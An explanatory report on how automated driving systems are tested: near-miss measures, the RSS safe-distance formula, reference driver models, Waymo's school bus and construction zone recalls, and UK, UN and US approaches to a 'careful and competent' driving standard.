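Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at about one per million hours. At 30 mph, a million hours is 30 million miles. A system with the same accident rate would still have about a 37% chance of covering that distance without a fatal accident, so doing so would be weak evidence of safety. They argue that society will expect machines to be 1,000 times safer, which raises the distance to 30 billion miles. Any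 change to the planning software might introduce a new fault, so those miles would have to be driven again. These are round figures, and minor crashes are much more common, but data on the most serious crashes takes the longest to collect.

Crash reports also leave out much of what road users did beforehand, as *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) points out. Researchers therefore also study near misses, situations without contact in which a measured time or distance margin fell below a threshold, or the braking needed to avoid a collision exceeded one.

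### Time to collision

Time to collision (TTC) is the time left before two road users collide if neither changes speed or direction. For a car following another, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. To calculate it, a tester needs the position and speed of both vehicles. When the pedestrian appears 30 m ahead of the example car, which is travelling at 20 m/s, the TTC is 1.5 seconds.

*AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark of computer-generated driving scenarios, takes the lowest TTC in each run and counts it as a near miss below 1.0 seconds and as an unsafe event below 0.5 seconds. Fixed thresholds work poorly across different speeds. At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop. When its TTC to a stationary obstacle falls to 1.0 seconds, the obstacle is 20 m away, so braking can no longer prevent the collision. In a traffic jam, a car moving at 2 m/s has a TTC of 0.5 seconds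 when it is 1 m from the stopped car in front, but it can still stop with gentle braking.

TTC also misses tailgating. If one car follows 5 m behind another and both are travelling at 20 m/s, the gap is not closing and the TTC is undefined. Some researchers instead use the inverse of TTC, which is one of the measures in *Method for Comparison of Surrogate Safety Measures in Multi-Vehicle Scenarios* (2023). The inverse avoids dividing by zero, but it still indicates no danger in this example.

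If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², the gap shrinks to 4 m after half a second and the closing speed reaches 4 m/s. The TTC is now 1.0 seconds, but because the front car is still slowing down, the cars will collide in about 0.6 seconds unless the rear car brakes.

When two road users' paths cross, testers can use post-encroachment time, the interval between the first leaving the crossing zone and the second arriving. If a pedestrian clears the car's path 0.3 seconds before the car gets there, the post-encroachment time is 0.3 seconds. It requires no prediction, but testers can calculate it only after the second road user arrives.

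### Headway

Time headway is the gap divided by the speed of the rear car, and needs no other measurements. It is the time the rear driver has to react if the front car brakes, so it does detect tailgating. In the example with a 5 m gap, it is 0.25 seconds.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets a minimum headway for automated lane keeping systems, which drive on motorways and similar roads while a human remains available to take over. For a car, the minimum rises from 1.0 seconds at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, a gap of 26.7 m. Above 60 km/h, national rules apply.

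Headway does not depend on the speed of the vehicle in front. A headway of 1.5 seconds is ordinary behind a car moving at the same speed, but an emergency if the vehicle ahead is stationary. Headway can also shrink suddenly when another driver cuts in. The regulation therefore lets the system restore the gap at the next opportunity, without harsh braking unless there is an emergency.

### Required deceleration

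Required deceleration is how hard a car must brake, starting now, to avoid a collision. If the vehicle ahead keeps a constant speed, required deceleration is the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap. This equals the closing speed divided by twice the time to collision (TTC), so a TTC of 1.5 seconds requires braking at 6.7 m/s² when the closing speed is 20 m/s, but only 1.7 m/s² when it is 5 m/s. Required deceleration therefore distinguishes an emergency from a traffic jam better than TTC does.

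Regulation No. 157 defines an "imminent collision risk" as one that the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s². Under the same regulation, an ordinary lane change must not force a vehicle approaching from behind to brake harder than 3 m/s², unless national traffic rules are more specific. A tester could use this limit to detect dangerous lane changes that make other drivers brake or swerve without contact with the self-driving car.

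The measure can also show when a test is impossible to pass by braking. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) inserts obstacles into the path of learned driving models and marks a collision as unavoidable if no constant deceleration of up to 8 m/s² would prevent it. With a look-ahead time of half a second, 22% of the samples in one dataset and 28% in the other met this criterion. Excluding these samples barely changed the results.

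The formula does not account for reaction time, and if both cars are travelling at the same speed, it gives zero at the moment the car in front starts braking. The result also needs comparing with the available grip, because a car can brake at 6 m/s² on dry tarmac but not on ice. A car that cannot stop in time may still be able to steer around the obstacle.

### The safe distance of RSS

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical rules that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at Mobileye. It formalises the legal duty to take reasonable care, starting from common-sense rules such as "Do not hit someone from behind".

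For one car following another, RSS uses a worst case. The front car brakes as hard as anyone can reasonably expect. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes at a set minimum rate until it stops. The safe distance is the gap that just prevents a collision:

*d* = *vt* + *at*²/2 + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*c*)

Here *v* is the speed of the rear car, *u* the speed of the front car, *t* the response time, *a* the acceleration during that time, *b* the rear car's minimum braking and *c* the front car's maximum braking. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

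The table applies the formula to two cars travelling at 20 m/s. Both columns use an acceleration of 3 m/s² and front-car braking of 8 m/s².

| Part of the distance | Response 1 s, own braking 4 m/s² | Response 0.5 s, own braking 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Travelled during the response time at constant speed | 20.0 m | 10.0 m |
| Added by accelerating during the response time | 1.5 m | 0.4 m |
| Rear car's braking distance | 66.1 m | 38.5 m |
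| Front car's braking distance, subtracted | −25.0 m | −25.0 m |
| Safe distance | 62.6 m | 23.9 m |

A car 40 m behind another, with a headway of two seconds, is too close under the cautious settings, which require 62.6 m, but has 16 m to spare under the lenient ones. The cautious distance falls to 45 m if the rear car is assumed to hold its speed during the response time instead of accelerating. At 60 km/h, the minimum gap in Regulation No. 157 is 26.7 m, between the RSS distances of about 49 m (cautious) and 19 m (lenient).

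Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because choosing them involves a trade-off. If the front car brakes harder than the assumed maximum, the safety guarantee no longer holds. But if the assumed maximum is infinite, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as stationary. In the cautious example, that raises the safe distance to 87.6 m, which would be impractical in dense traffic.

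For cars approaching each other, RSS adds together the distances that both need to stop. Suppose the example car uses the oncoming lane to pass the parked van while another car approaches, both at 20 m/s. RSS assumes that the car on the wrong side brakes harder. If both cars accelerate at 3 m/s² during a response time of 1 second, then the example car brakes at 6 m/s² and the other at 4 m/s², they need to be 153 m apart.

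Whether a car violates RSS when the gap ahead is shorter than the safe distance depends on how it responds, since another car may have cut in. While the gap is unsafe, the rear car must not exceed the assumed acceleration during its response time, and must then brake at the minimum rate or harder. If it has stopped, it must not move off until the gap is safe. Basing a failure condition on this response, rather than on distance alone, would avoid penalising a car for another car's cut-in.

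Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car following these rules will not hit the car ahead as long as the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised RSS and proved that it prevents collisions along the direction of travel, using KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems. These proofs are strong evidence for the rules but do not show that a particular car obeys them. The car's sensors might measure the gap incorrectly, or its brakes might not reach the minimum rate on a wet road.

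The next table applies the measures to four situations. The last column gives the safe distance with the cautious settings, then with the lenient ones.

| Situation | TTC | Headway | Required deceleration | RSS safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m behind a car, both at 20 m/s | Undefined | 0.25 s | 0 | 62.6 m or 23.9 m |
| 40 m behind a car, both at 20 m/s | Undefined | 2 s | 0 | 62.6 m or 23.9 m |
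| 30 m from a stationary car, at 20 m/s | 1.5 s | 1.5 s | 6.7 m/s² | 87.6 m or 48.9 m |
| 1 m from a stationary car, at 2 m/s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 6.6 m or 2.4 m |

The traffic jam in the last row is the most dangerous situation by TTC, although any collision there would be at walking pace. The gap is also too short under RSS, but this matters less because the RSS rules only require the car to brake. A tester should use at least two measures, such as headway for ordinary following and required deceleration for closing gaps.

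### Reference driver models

A margin measures how close a car came to a collision, but not whether a good driver would have avoided it. A reference driver model is a formula for how an attentive human would react. The evaluator simulates the same situation with the model in control. If the model avoids the collision, the collision was preventable and the ADS should have avoided it too. Otherwise, the ADS can only reduce the severity, as *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains.

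Regulation No. 157 sets a separate fixed criterion for cut-ins. The system must avoid the collision if the TTC exceeds

(closing speed)/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

at the moment when the other vehicle's front tyre is 30 cm over the lane marking. This allows for a delay of 0.35 seconds followed by braking at 6 m/s². If the other car is 10 m/s slower, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or 11.8 m. A system that hits a car cutting in 12 m ahead fails, while the criterion does not cover a cut-in at 11 m. It applies only if the other vehicle keeps a constant, lower speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

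Annex 3 of the regulation describes two driver models that give guidance on which collisions are preventable. In both, the simulated driver can brake but never steers. One model uses fixed thresholds to represent what the regulation calls a "competent and careful" human driver. This driver notices a cut-in when the other vehicle's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of that vehicle's lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes only if the TTC is below 2 seconds.

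The total delay is 1.15 seconds however quickly the other car moves over. If a 1.8 m wide car cuts in from a 3.5 m wide lane at a sideways speed of 1 m/s, with a TTC already below 2 seconds, it is about 0.7 m into the next lane when the model brakes. At 2 m/s, its whole width is in that lane by then.

The other model, the fuzzy safety model, predicts whether the vehicles' paths will meet. It calculates two danger scores between 0 and 1 (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025, *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*). One score rises when the car is not driving defensively, and the model brakes in proportion to it, at up to 4 m/s². If the other score shows that a collision is imminent, the model can brake at up to 6 m/s².

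Waymo uses its own model, NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired road user with their eyes on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how the model responds sooner when a conflict develops faster. The relationship is a straight line fitted to data from human drivers who were looking at the road. Waymo can make the test stricter by lowering the line's intercept, which shortens every response time by the same amount. It uses a lower intercept for conflicts with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users than for conflicts with vehicles, so its ADS has to match a quicker human when vulnerable road users are involved.

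The result also depends on when the reference driver model takes over. Suppose the model takes one second to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s². If it takes over at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the pedestrian appears 30 m away, it hits them at 56 km/h. The controllers that hit the pedestrian at 10 and 40 km/h would both do better than that, and the collision would count as unpreventable. But the model could have stopped in time if it had slowed to 55 km/h before reaching the van. To avoid excusing excessive speed, the evaluator should also run the model from several seconds earlier and let it choose its own speed.

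Even an accurate model of a human gives only a minimum standard. Regulation No. 157 states that an automated system may be able to prevent some collisions that a human could not. It also requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another.

### Comparing the models with real drivers

Olleja and colleagues tested both models from Regulation No. 157 on 38 cut-ins from SHRP2, a US study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving on public roads. In each case, the real driver had braked and narrowly avoided a crash. The researchers reconstructed each scene, removed the driver's braking and kept the car at a constant speed until the model braked.

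The threshold model did not brake in four cases, none of which ended in a crash. In the other 34, it braked later than the human 27 times, with a median delay of 0.5 seconds, and crashed three times. In all three crashes, the other vehicle had moved sideways relatively quickly, which fits the problem with a fixed delay. The fuzzy model never crashed. It braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 cases, and its median lead across all cases was 0.7 seconds. In five cases, it was more than two seconds early, and once it braked for a vehicle two lanes away.

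If nobody had braked, 24 of the 38 cases would have ended in a crash. The threshold model therefore failed in 3 of the 24 cases that needed a response, or 13%. The human drivers avoided every crash, but this is weak evidence of their skill because the researchers had selected only near-crashes. A fairer comparison of crash avoidance would include cases where attentive humans crashed. The sample was also small, and about two-thirds of the drivers were under 35. The delays are still good evidence that the threshold model reacts too slowly to sudden cut-ins.

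An evaluator using the threshold model might excuse an ADS for a crash that ordinary drivers avoid. The fuzzy model could cause the opposite error. If a car drifts slightly within its lane and cuts in sharply two seconds later, the fuzzy model might brake at the drift and avoid the crash. The evaluator would then call the crash preventable, even though a careful human would have had no reason to brake that early. According to Olleja and colleagues, an earlier study of ordinary motorway traffic found that the fuzzy model often braked for vehicles that never left their lane.

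*Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) simulates a driver that gathers evidence over time before changing its plan, and can steer as well as brake. The model reproduced the main features of human behaviour in three types of conflict. When the researchers made it replan at every time step instead, it responded much faster than people do. This suggests a realistic reference driver needs some delay before changing its plan. However, three types of conflict are not enough to validate a model for city driving.

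The way testers describe a scenario also limits what a test can cover. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) examine this problem for the benchmarks in Regulation No. 157 in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*. If testers describe a cut-in only by its distance, its sideways speed and a constant forward speed, the test cannot include a driver who cuts in and then brakes. An ADS could therefore match the reference driver in every simulated cut-in and still do worse than that driver on the road.

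The newer UN rules do not prescribe a driver model. A 2026 proposal for their guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, uses the competent and careful driver as a general point of comparison and lists reference drivers as one of several approaches, without presuming that any is better. This avoids writing a flawed model into law. But manufacturers would choose the model themselves, so they should have to publish its response times and show how it performs on real crashes and near-crashes.

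### Do near misses predict crashes?

Near misses are useful as warnings only if they help predict crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that this link holds in rare, difficult situations. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), which studies hard braking as an indicator of risky stretches of road, also treats the validity of such measures as a central issue.

The severity of near-crashes is also hard to grade. *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* points out that they involve no impact, injury or damage to measure, and that people can perceive the same event very differently.

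Some evidence still supports using near-crashes to study crash risk. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* analysed an earlier naturalistic driving study and found that the factors that often contributed to crashes generally also often contributed to near-crashes. In July 2026, *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* reported on 2,000 near-crashes from SHRP2 that raters had graded by severity. It concluded that near-crashes of moderate and high severity are useful for studying crash risk, but that their validity needs improvement for extreme crashes, which are the ones developers most want to prevent.

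In October 2026, the European Commission presented an analysis of SHRP2 data containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The analysis used the area under the curve (AUC) to test how well simple measures distinguish crashes from normal driving. The AUC was 0.883 for distance headway (the gap to the vehicle ahead in metres) and 0.832 for time to collision (TTC).

An AUC of 0.883 means that distance headway ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect measure would score 1.

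This is a good result for such simple measures, but it does not show that near misses predict crashes. The AUC reflects how well the measures separate crashes from normal driving, and two cars about to collide are usually close together. It also does not show how early a warning comes, or whether a driver with many near misses will later have more crashes.

Most alarms can be false even when a detector's AUC is high. Suppose a detector flags 80% of the stretches of driving that end in a crash and 20% of those that don't. If one stretch in 100,000 ends in a crash, the detector raises about 25,000 false alarms for each crash it catches, which is too many for a developer to investigate.

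More complex measures may do better. *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* trained a model on everyday driving without labelling any of it as dangerous. On 2,591 crashes and near-crashes, the model gave a median warning of 2.6 seconds. It scored 0.9 on the area under the precision-recall curve, a related measure that accounts for how many alarms are correct. However, that score depends on how common dangerous events are in the test data, so it could be much lower in ordinary traffic.

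Another method, extreme value theory, extrapolates from near misses to crashes. Researchers fit a statistical curve to the smallest observed margins and estimate how often the margin would reach zero. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) used this method to estimate crash risk along a road in Miami, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.89. The extrapolation works only if crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. It would miss a crash in which a driver never saw the other car and so had no near misses beforehand.

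The number of near-crashes per crash also varies with the type of conflict. The Commission's data contain fewer than four near-crashes for every crash. When Olleja and colleagues searched SHRP2 for vehicles cutting in or merging, they found 682 near-crashes and only three crashes, a ratio of 227 to one. The ratios are only roughly comparable because the two groups used different selection criteria, but using a single rate to convert near-crashes to crashes would clearly be misleading.

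The ratio is likely to differ again for an ADS. A system that reacts within 0.2 seconds might follow other cars closely and have many near misses but few collisions. Another might drive smoothly almost all the time but fail to recognise people lying in the road, and so have few near misses before a fatal crash. Until someone has measured the ratio for a particular system, its developer can use near misses to find dangerous situations but not to estimate how many people the system will hurt. A fall in near misses after a software update also needs checking, because the new version may leave longer gaps to other cars but still fail to recognise people lying in the road.

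## Defining acceptable driving behaviour

A robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus at 20 mph has driven unacceptably even if it hits no one, stays on the road and comes near no child, because a child could have stepped out from behind the bus too late for the car to stop. Tests for contact, road position and near misses would not detect this failure. A requirement on behaviour would, because it forbids passing the bus whether or not anyone is in danger at the time.

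### School buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arm was out. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus near students who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. The agency learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

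Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the cars' failure to stay stopped for school buses to a conflict between two aims. A car had to stay stopped while a school bus had its signals on, but also had to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which included school buses. Both aims are reasonable, but the software put them in the wrong order after a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted what other road users would do. It sometimes determined that a car stopped for a bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

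Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in the number of buses its cars had passed. Between 5 and 17 November, the company sent out an urgent update that stopped the software from prioritising getting out of the way over staying stopped. In December, after its safety board also looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault but no collisions.

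Those citations span about seven weeks, so at two million miles a week there was roughly one per 1.2 million miles. The rate is low partly because the cars met no school bus for most of those miles. A better measure would divide the number of buses passed illegally by the number of stopped buses the cars met. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of stopped buses.

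The update did not end the problem. On 24 November, Topka (2025) emailed Waymo on NHTSA's behalf to ask about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district wanted the cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. After another incident on 1 December, a district official said the changes had not resolved the issue (Fox Business, *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*).

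The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, describes a later case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus picking up students. The car sent its remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms.

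The November update corrected the order of two aims but did not help when a person gave the car wrong information. A tester who only recreated the September fault might have approved the updated software. The failure condition should therefore be that the vehicle passed the bus, whatever the cause, including mistakes by remote staff.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo said the update was complete, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. This shows that the behaviour continued, but not that it was as frequent as before, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the period after the update is much longer. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according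 to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), but citations do not capture every violation because somebody has to record the car and report it.

NHTSA defined the behaviour it was investigating as passing a school bus that is preparing to load or unload passengers, doing so, or finishing, or passing at any time while the stop arm is out. A tester could check the stop arm in a recording. The preparation stage is harder to check, because a car may be too close to stop when the arm starts to move. At 35 mph, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 23 m to stop. If it is 15 m away when the arm starts to move, the tester should ask whether it had already slowed for the bus's amber warning lights.

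### Construction zones

Waymo's freeway problem began in Phoenix in April 2026. On six occasions, its cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations handled closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction lanes.

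Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The first is a perception problem. The second resembles the school bus fault, in that the software prioritised a reasonable aim over a more important one. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that one passenger told CBS News the car sped up although there were lights and police ahead.

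A drivable-area check could miss all 13 entries, since a closed lane is still paved and the map may not show the closure. The tester should mark the closed area and measure the car's speed inside it, because a car that enters by mistake and slows down is much less dangerous to workers than one that continues at freeway speed. With the same reaction time and braking as before, a car needs about 71 m to stop from 30 m/s and 22 m from 15 m/s.

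Waymo took its cars off freeways on 19 May and on 8 June decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. By 29 June, it had installed software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car if it may be inside one. Slowing the car is useful because it does not depend on definitely identifying a construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned closures and allow more help from remote staff.

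Waymo's cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and passengers could book freeway routes again from 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). The return reflects the company's confidence in the remedy but is not evidence that it works. The recall report gives the number of entries but not the number of construction zones the cars encountered, so there is no failure rate to compare with later driving. Caution is also warranted because the measures Waymo took after the Phoenix events did not prevent those in the Bay Area a month later.

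### The competent and careful driver

Before these incidents, a test designer might not have thought of a car that stops for a bus and then moves out of its way. Regulators therefore also use a general standard. The UN rules compare the ADS with a "competent and careful" human driver, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the phrase "careful and competent".

Under the British act, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. Ministers must judge this with particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles. The act requires the statement to aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads safer than they would be without self-driving vehicles. The Department for Transport published a draft for consultation in June 2026 in *Automated Vehicles* (2026).

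The department stresses that a careful and competent driver is better than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had considered this standard and two others: a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and an overall record safer than the average human driver's.

The choice of standard matters for the school bus case. The department cites Waymo research that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. A company with such a record could still pass school buses, because passing a bus rarely leads to a crash. It might then meet a standard based on the average driver's crashes but not the "careful and competent" standard.

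The draft has ten principles. Several concern general driving skill, such as keeping control of the vehicle, responding to hazards early, adapting to road and weather conditions, and behaving predictably. Others require the vehicle to obey traffic law and the Highway Code, interact safely with emergency services and vulnerable road users, and stay within the limits of its design. The vehicle should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any one group, which addresses Koopman and Widen's example of a technology that saves lives overall but kills more pedestrians.

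These principles are easier to apply to some drives than others. Obeying the law includes following temporary restrictions at roadworks, so a car that drove into a closed lane would clearly violate that principle. Another principle calls for "timely and contextually appropriate action" to avoid harm, but an assessor would still have to decide whether a car that starts braking 1.2 seconds after a pedestrian appears has acted in time.

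The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out. British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, collision risk varies between types of road, and some police data are unreliable at local level. Collision figures also become available after the decision to authorise the vehicle, whereas an assessor can examine its behaviour beforehand.

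The department expects that if each vehicle behaves carefully and competently, the fleet will be as safe as careful and competent drivers. The school bus case shows a weakness in this reasoning. Waymo's cars already had the feature for clearing the way, but it caused this problem only after an update changed a different part of the software. An assessor who approved the behaviour in July would have been wrong by late September. The behaviour tests therefore need repeating after updates, including those that seem unrelated to the behaviour.

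### Two ways to apply the standard

In May 2026, the United Kingdom proposed that the UN guidance name two ways to apply the driver standard, according to UNECE. A manufacturer could compare its ADS with a reference driver or assess the system's behaviour. Under the later text, as summarised by UNECE, manufacturers may combine approaches. They are asked to explain how they define the driver, take account of national differences, and select and process any data on human drivers appropriately, although the text does not specify what counts as appropriate.

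A reference driver, simulated with a formula for reaction and braking, works best for judging whether the ADS could have avoided a collision. It is less useful for the school bus, where there was no collision. The evaluator would have to ask what the reference driver would do there, which depends on whose driving went into the model.

In the January incident in Austin, NTSB investigators counted six vehicles that passed the bus, and only one was a Waymo. A model based on everyone who drove down that street that morning might pass the bus too. The British draft would avoid this by using data from unimpaired, undistracted drivers who obey traffic rules. But if the evaluator removes everyone who breaks the rule, the remaining drivers obey it by definition, so the standard here comes from the law and the driving data add nothing.

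Data on how careful drivers behave are more useful where the law gives no exact answer, such as how much room to leave when passing a cyclist on an open road. Even then, the evaluator has to choose which point in the distribution is the limit, because the word "careful" does not determine it. Suppose half of careful drivers leave at least 1.5 m and 90% leave at least 1.1 m. A car that leaves 1.2 m passes closer than most of them but is still within the range of ordinary careful driving, so it would fail a 1.5 m limit and meet a 1.1 m one.

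In the behaviour-based approach, an assessor checks whether the vehicle behaves as a good driver should. According to the Department for Transport, Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use, initially for pilot schemes. The Dutch approval authority, RDW, is considering a similar method for automated lane keeping. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, a demanding standard that is more precise than "careful drivers".

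Examiners can notice poor driving that leads to no near miss, such as approaching a crossing too fast, but they see only a limited range of situations. When a human passes a driving test, the examiner can usually assume some common sense about closed roads. That assumption is unsafe for a learned controller, which may drive perfectly through a hundred ordinary junctions and then misread a row of cones. Neither approach provides a list of situations that an assessment must include.

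In both approaches, acceptable driving depends on the country. Texas requires drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus on an undivided road, but a driver on the other side of a divided highway may continue. British law has no such duty, and under the Highway Code drivers should pass slowly and carefully. The same driving could therefore be a failure in Texas but acceptable in Britain. A network trained in one country also needs testing for learned behaviour that is wrong in another.

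### Testable competencies

The United States wants requirements that leave less room for interpretation. NHTSA plans to identify "behavioral competencies" for self-driving vehicles and tests to measure each one, according to Claims Journal. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said the aim was for a manufacturer to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". The agency plans to start by asking the public and the industry for comments. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the agency's separate voluntary guidance may also have chapters on work zones, behavioural competencies and driving under differing local laws.

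Certainty matters more in the US than in countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale, because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the law requires federal safety standards to be objective. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the car industry, made this argument in its comments on the draft UN rules. It supported adopting them but said that nobody had defined which human driver to use for the comparison or how to demonstrate equivalence. It made much the same complaint about "behavioral competency", a term that NHTSA's plan now relies on.

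The alliance also objected to requiring compliance with traffic rules, because American traffic laws differ between states and towns and often call for judgement. The objection is valid for rules such as "drive at a reasonable speed", which cannot serve as a pass/fail criterion. But other traffic laws are precise, and the duty to stop for a school bus is among the clearest. The alliance proposed basing such requirements on "unreasonable risk" instead, which is no easier to measure than careful driving.

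The UN rules have few fixed tests, so a manufacturer must also consider situations that no regulator has listed. If the rules were a closed list of tests, a company could be certain that its car complied without knowing whether it was safe.

If a regulator had tested Waymo's faulty software with one parked school bus on an otherwise empty track, the car might have waited correctly on every run. The fault appeared only when the software determined that the car was blocking someone. A better test would vary the traffic behind the car, the position of the bus and how long the bus stayed. It would still have missed the January incident unless it also included a remote assistant who gave the wrong answer.

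An open standard lets regulators act on a behaviour before anyone has written a test for it. NHTSA investigated the school bus incidents as a possible safety defect, although no federal vehicle standard specified how an ADS should behave near a school bus. However, a manufacturer may learn what an open standard requires only after its cars have broken it.

Regulators can combine fixed tests with a general duty to drive carefully, as China does. The tests suit situations where the law is clear and the danger is well known, such as stopped school buses, closed lanes and red lights. Passing the tests should not excuse a breach of the general duty. When an incident reveals a new kind of failure, the regulator can add a test for it. Morrison's certainty would then cover the listed competencies but not the vehicle's overall safety.

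### When law, custom and safety conflict

In Austin, the law and safety both required waiting, and only the custom of other drivers conflicted with this. Speed limits can be harder. Suppose 1,200 vehicles an hour travel along one motorway lane at 30 m/s, and a self-driving car joins them at the legal limit of 25 m/s. About 200 vehicles an hour will catch up with the car, and each will have to slow down or change lanes. If the car matches their speed instead, it breaks the law, and its braking distance at a deceleration of 8 m/s² grows from 39 m to 56 m.

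The British draft principles require the car to obey the speed limit, and this seems the better rule. A company that programmes its cars to speed is making a deliberate choice for a whole fleet, much like the company that programmed its cars to roll through stop signs. The car can reduce the conflict by keeping to the slow lane and joining at a long gap. Testers could also record how often it makes other drivers brake harder than 3 m/s², the limit that UN Regulation No. 157 sets for ordinary lane changes. A high count would show that the car chose its lane or gap poorly, even though its speed was legal.

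Excessive caution can also violate a requirement. Suppose the example car has stopped behind the parked van and needs six seconds in the oncoming lane to get past. Oncoming cars arrive ten seconds apart. A careful driver might accept a nine-second gap, which leaves a margin of three seconds. If the ADS requires 15 seconds, it will never go, and impatient drivers behind may pull out around both vehicles. An evaluator could record a failure if the car does not take three gaps in a row that a careful driver would have accepted. The limit of three is illustrative, and it should not apply if the car has another reason to wait, such as a pedestrian beside the van.

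There is little evidence on how people react to cautious driving. One respondent to the Department for Transport warned that a standard higher than "careful and competent" could provoke more aggressive driving by humans, but this was only an opinion. To test this, researchers would need to compare how often drivers overtake or cut in around cautious and more assertive versions of the same vehicle.

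Earlier rules could leave conflicts between traffic rules to a person. According to the rules for driver-assistance systems published on EUR-Lex, manoeuvres started by the system may not always comply with traffic rules, because traffic rules are complex and vary between countries, but the driver's continued involvement compensates for this. An ADS has no driver to compensate, so its developers must decide in advance which rule takes priority, ideally in a written ranking that others can examine.

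### How far people agree

If "careful and competent" is used to decide whether a drive failed, different people should reach similar verdicts on the same drive. Most of the British evidence covers what people think of the standard rather than how consistently they apply it. In the Law Commissions' consultation, everyone agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed on how much safer. When the government later proposed the competent and careful standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some respondents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one. People who answer consultations are not a representative sample of the public.

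The Department for Transport commissioned six workshops in three places to explore public opinion. Support for the standard was moderate and grew when participants understood that it was higher than average driving. They often found its wording ambiguous but could readily describe the behaviour they expected, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed. One participant suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark, and others liked the idea. These findings support describing the standard through behaviour, but people who agree that a driver should "anticipate hazards" may still disagree about whether a particular car did so.

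Jahangirova and colleagues asked people to rate a simulated car driving alone, and the raters agreed with each other only to a limited extent. Judging whether a car yielded properly to others would probably be harder.

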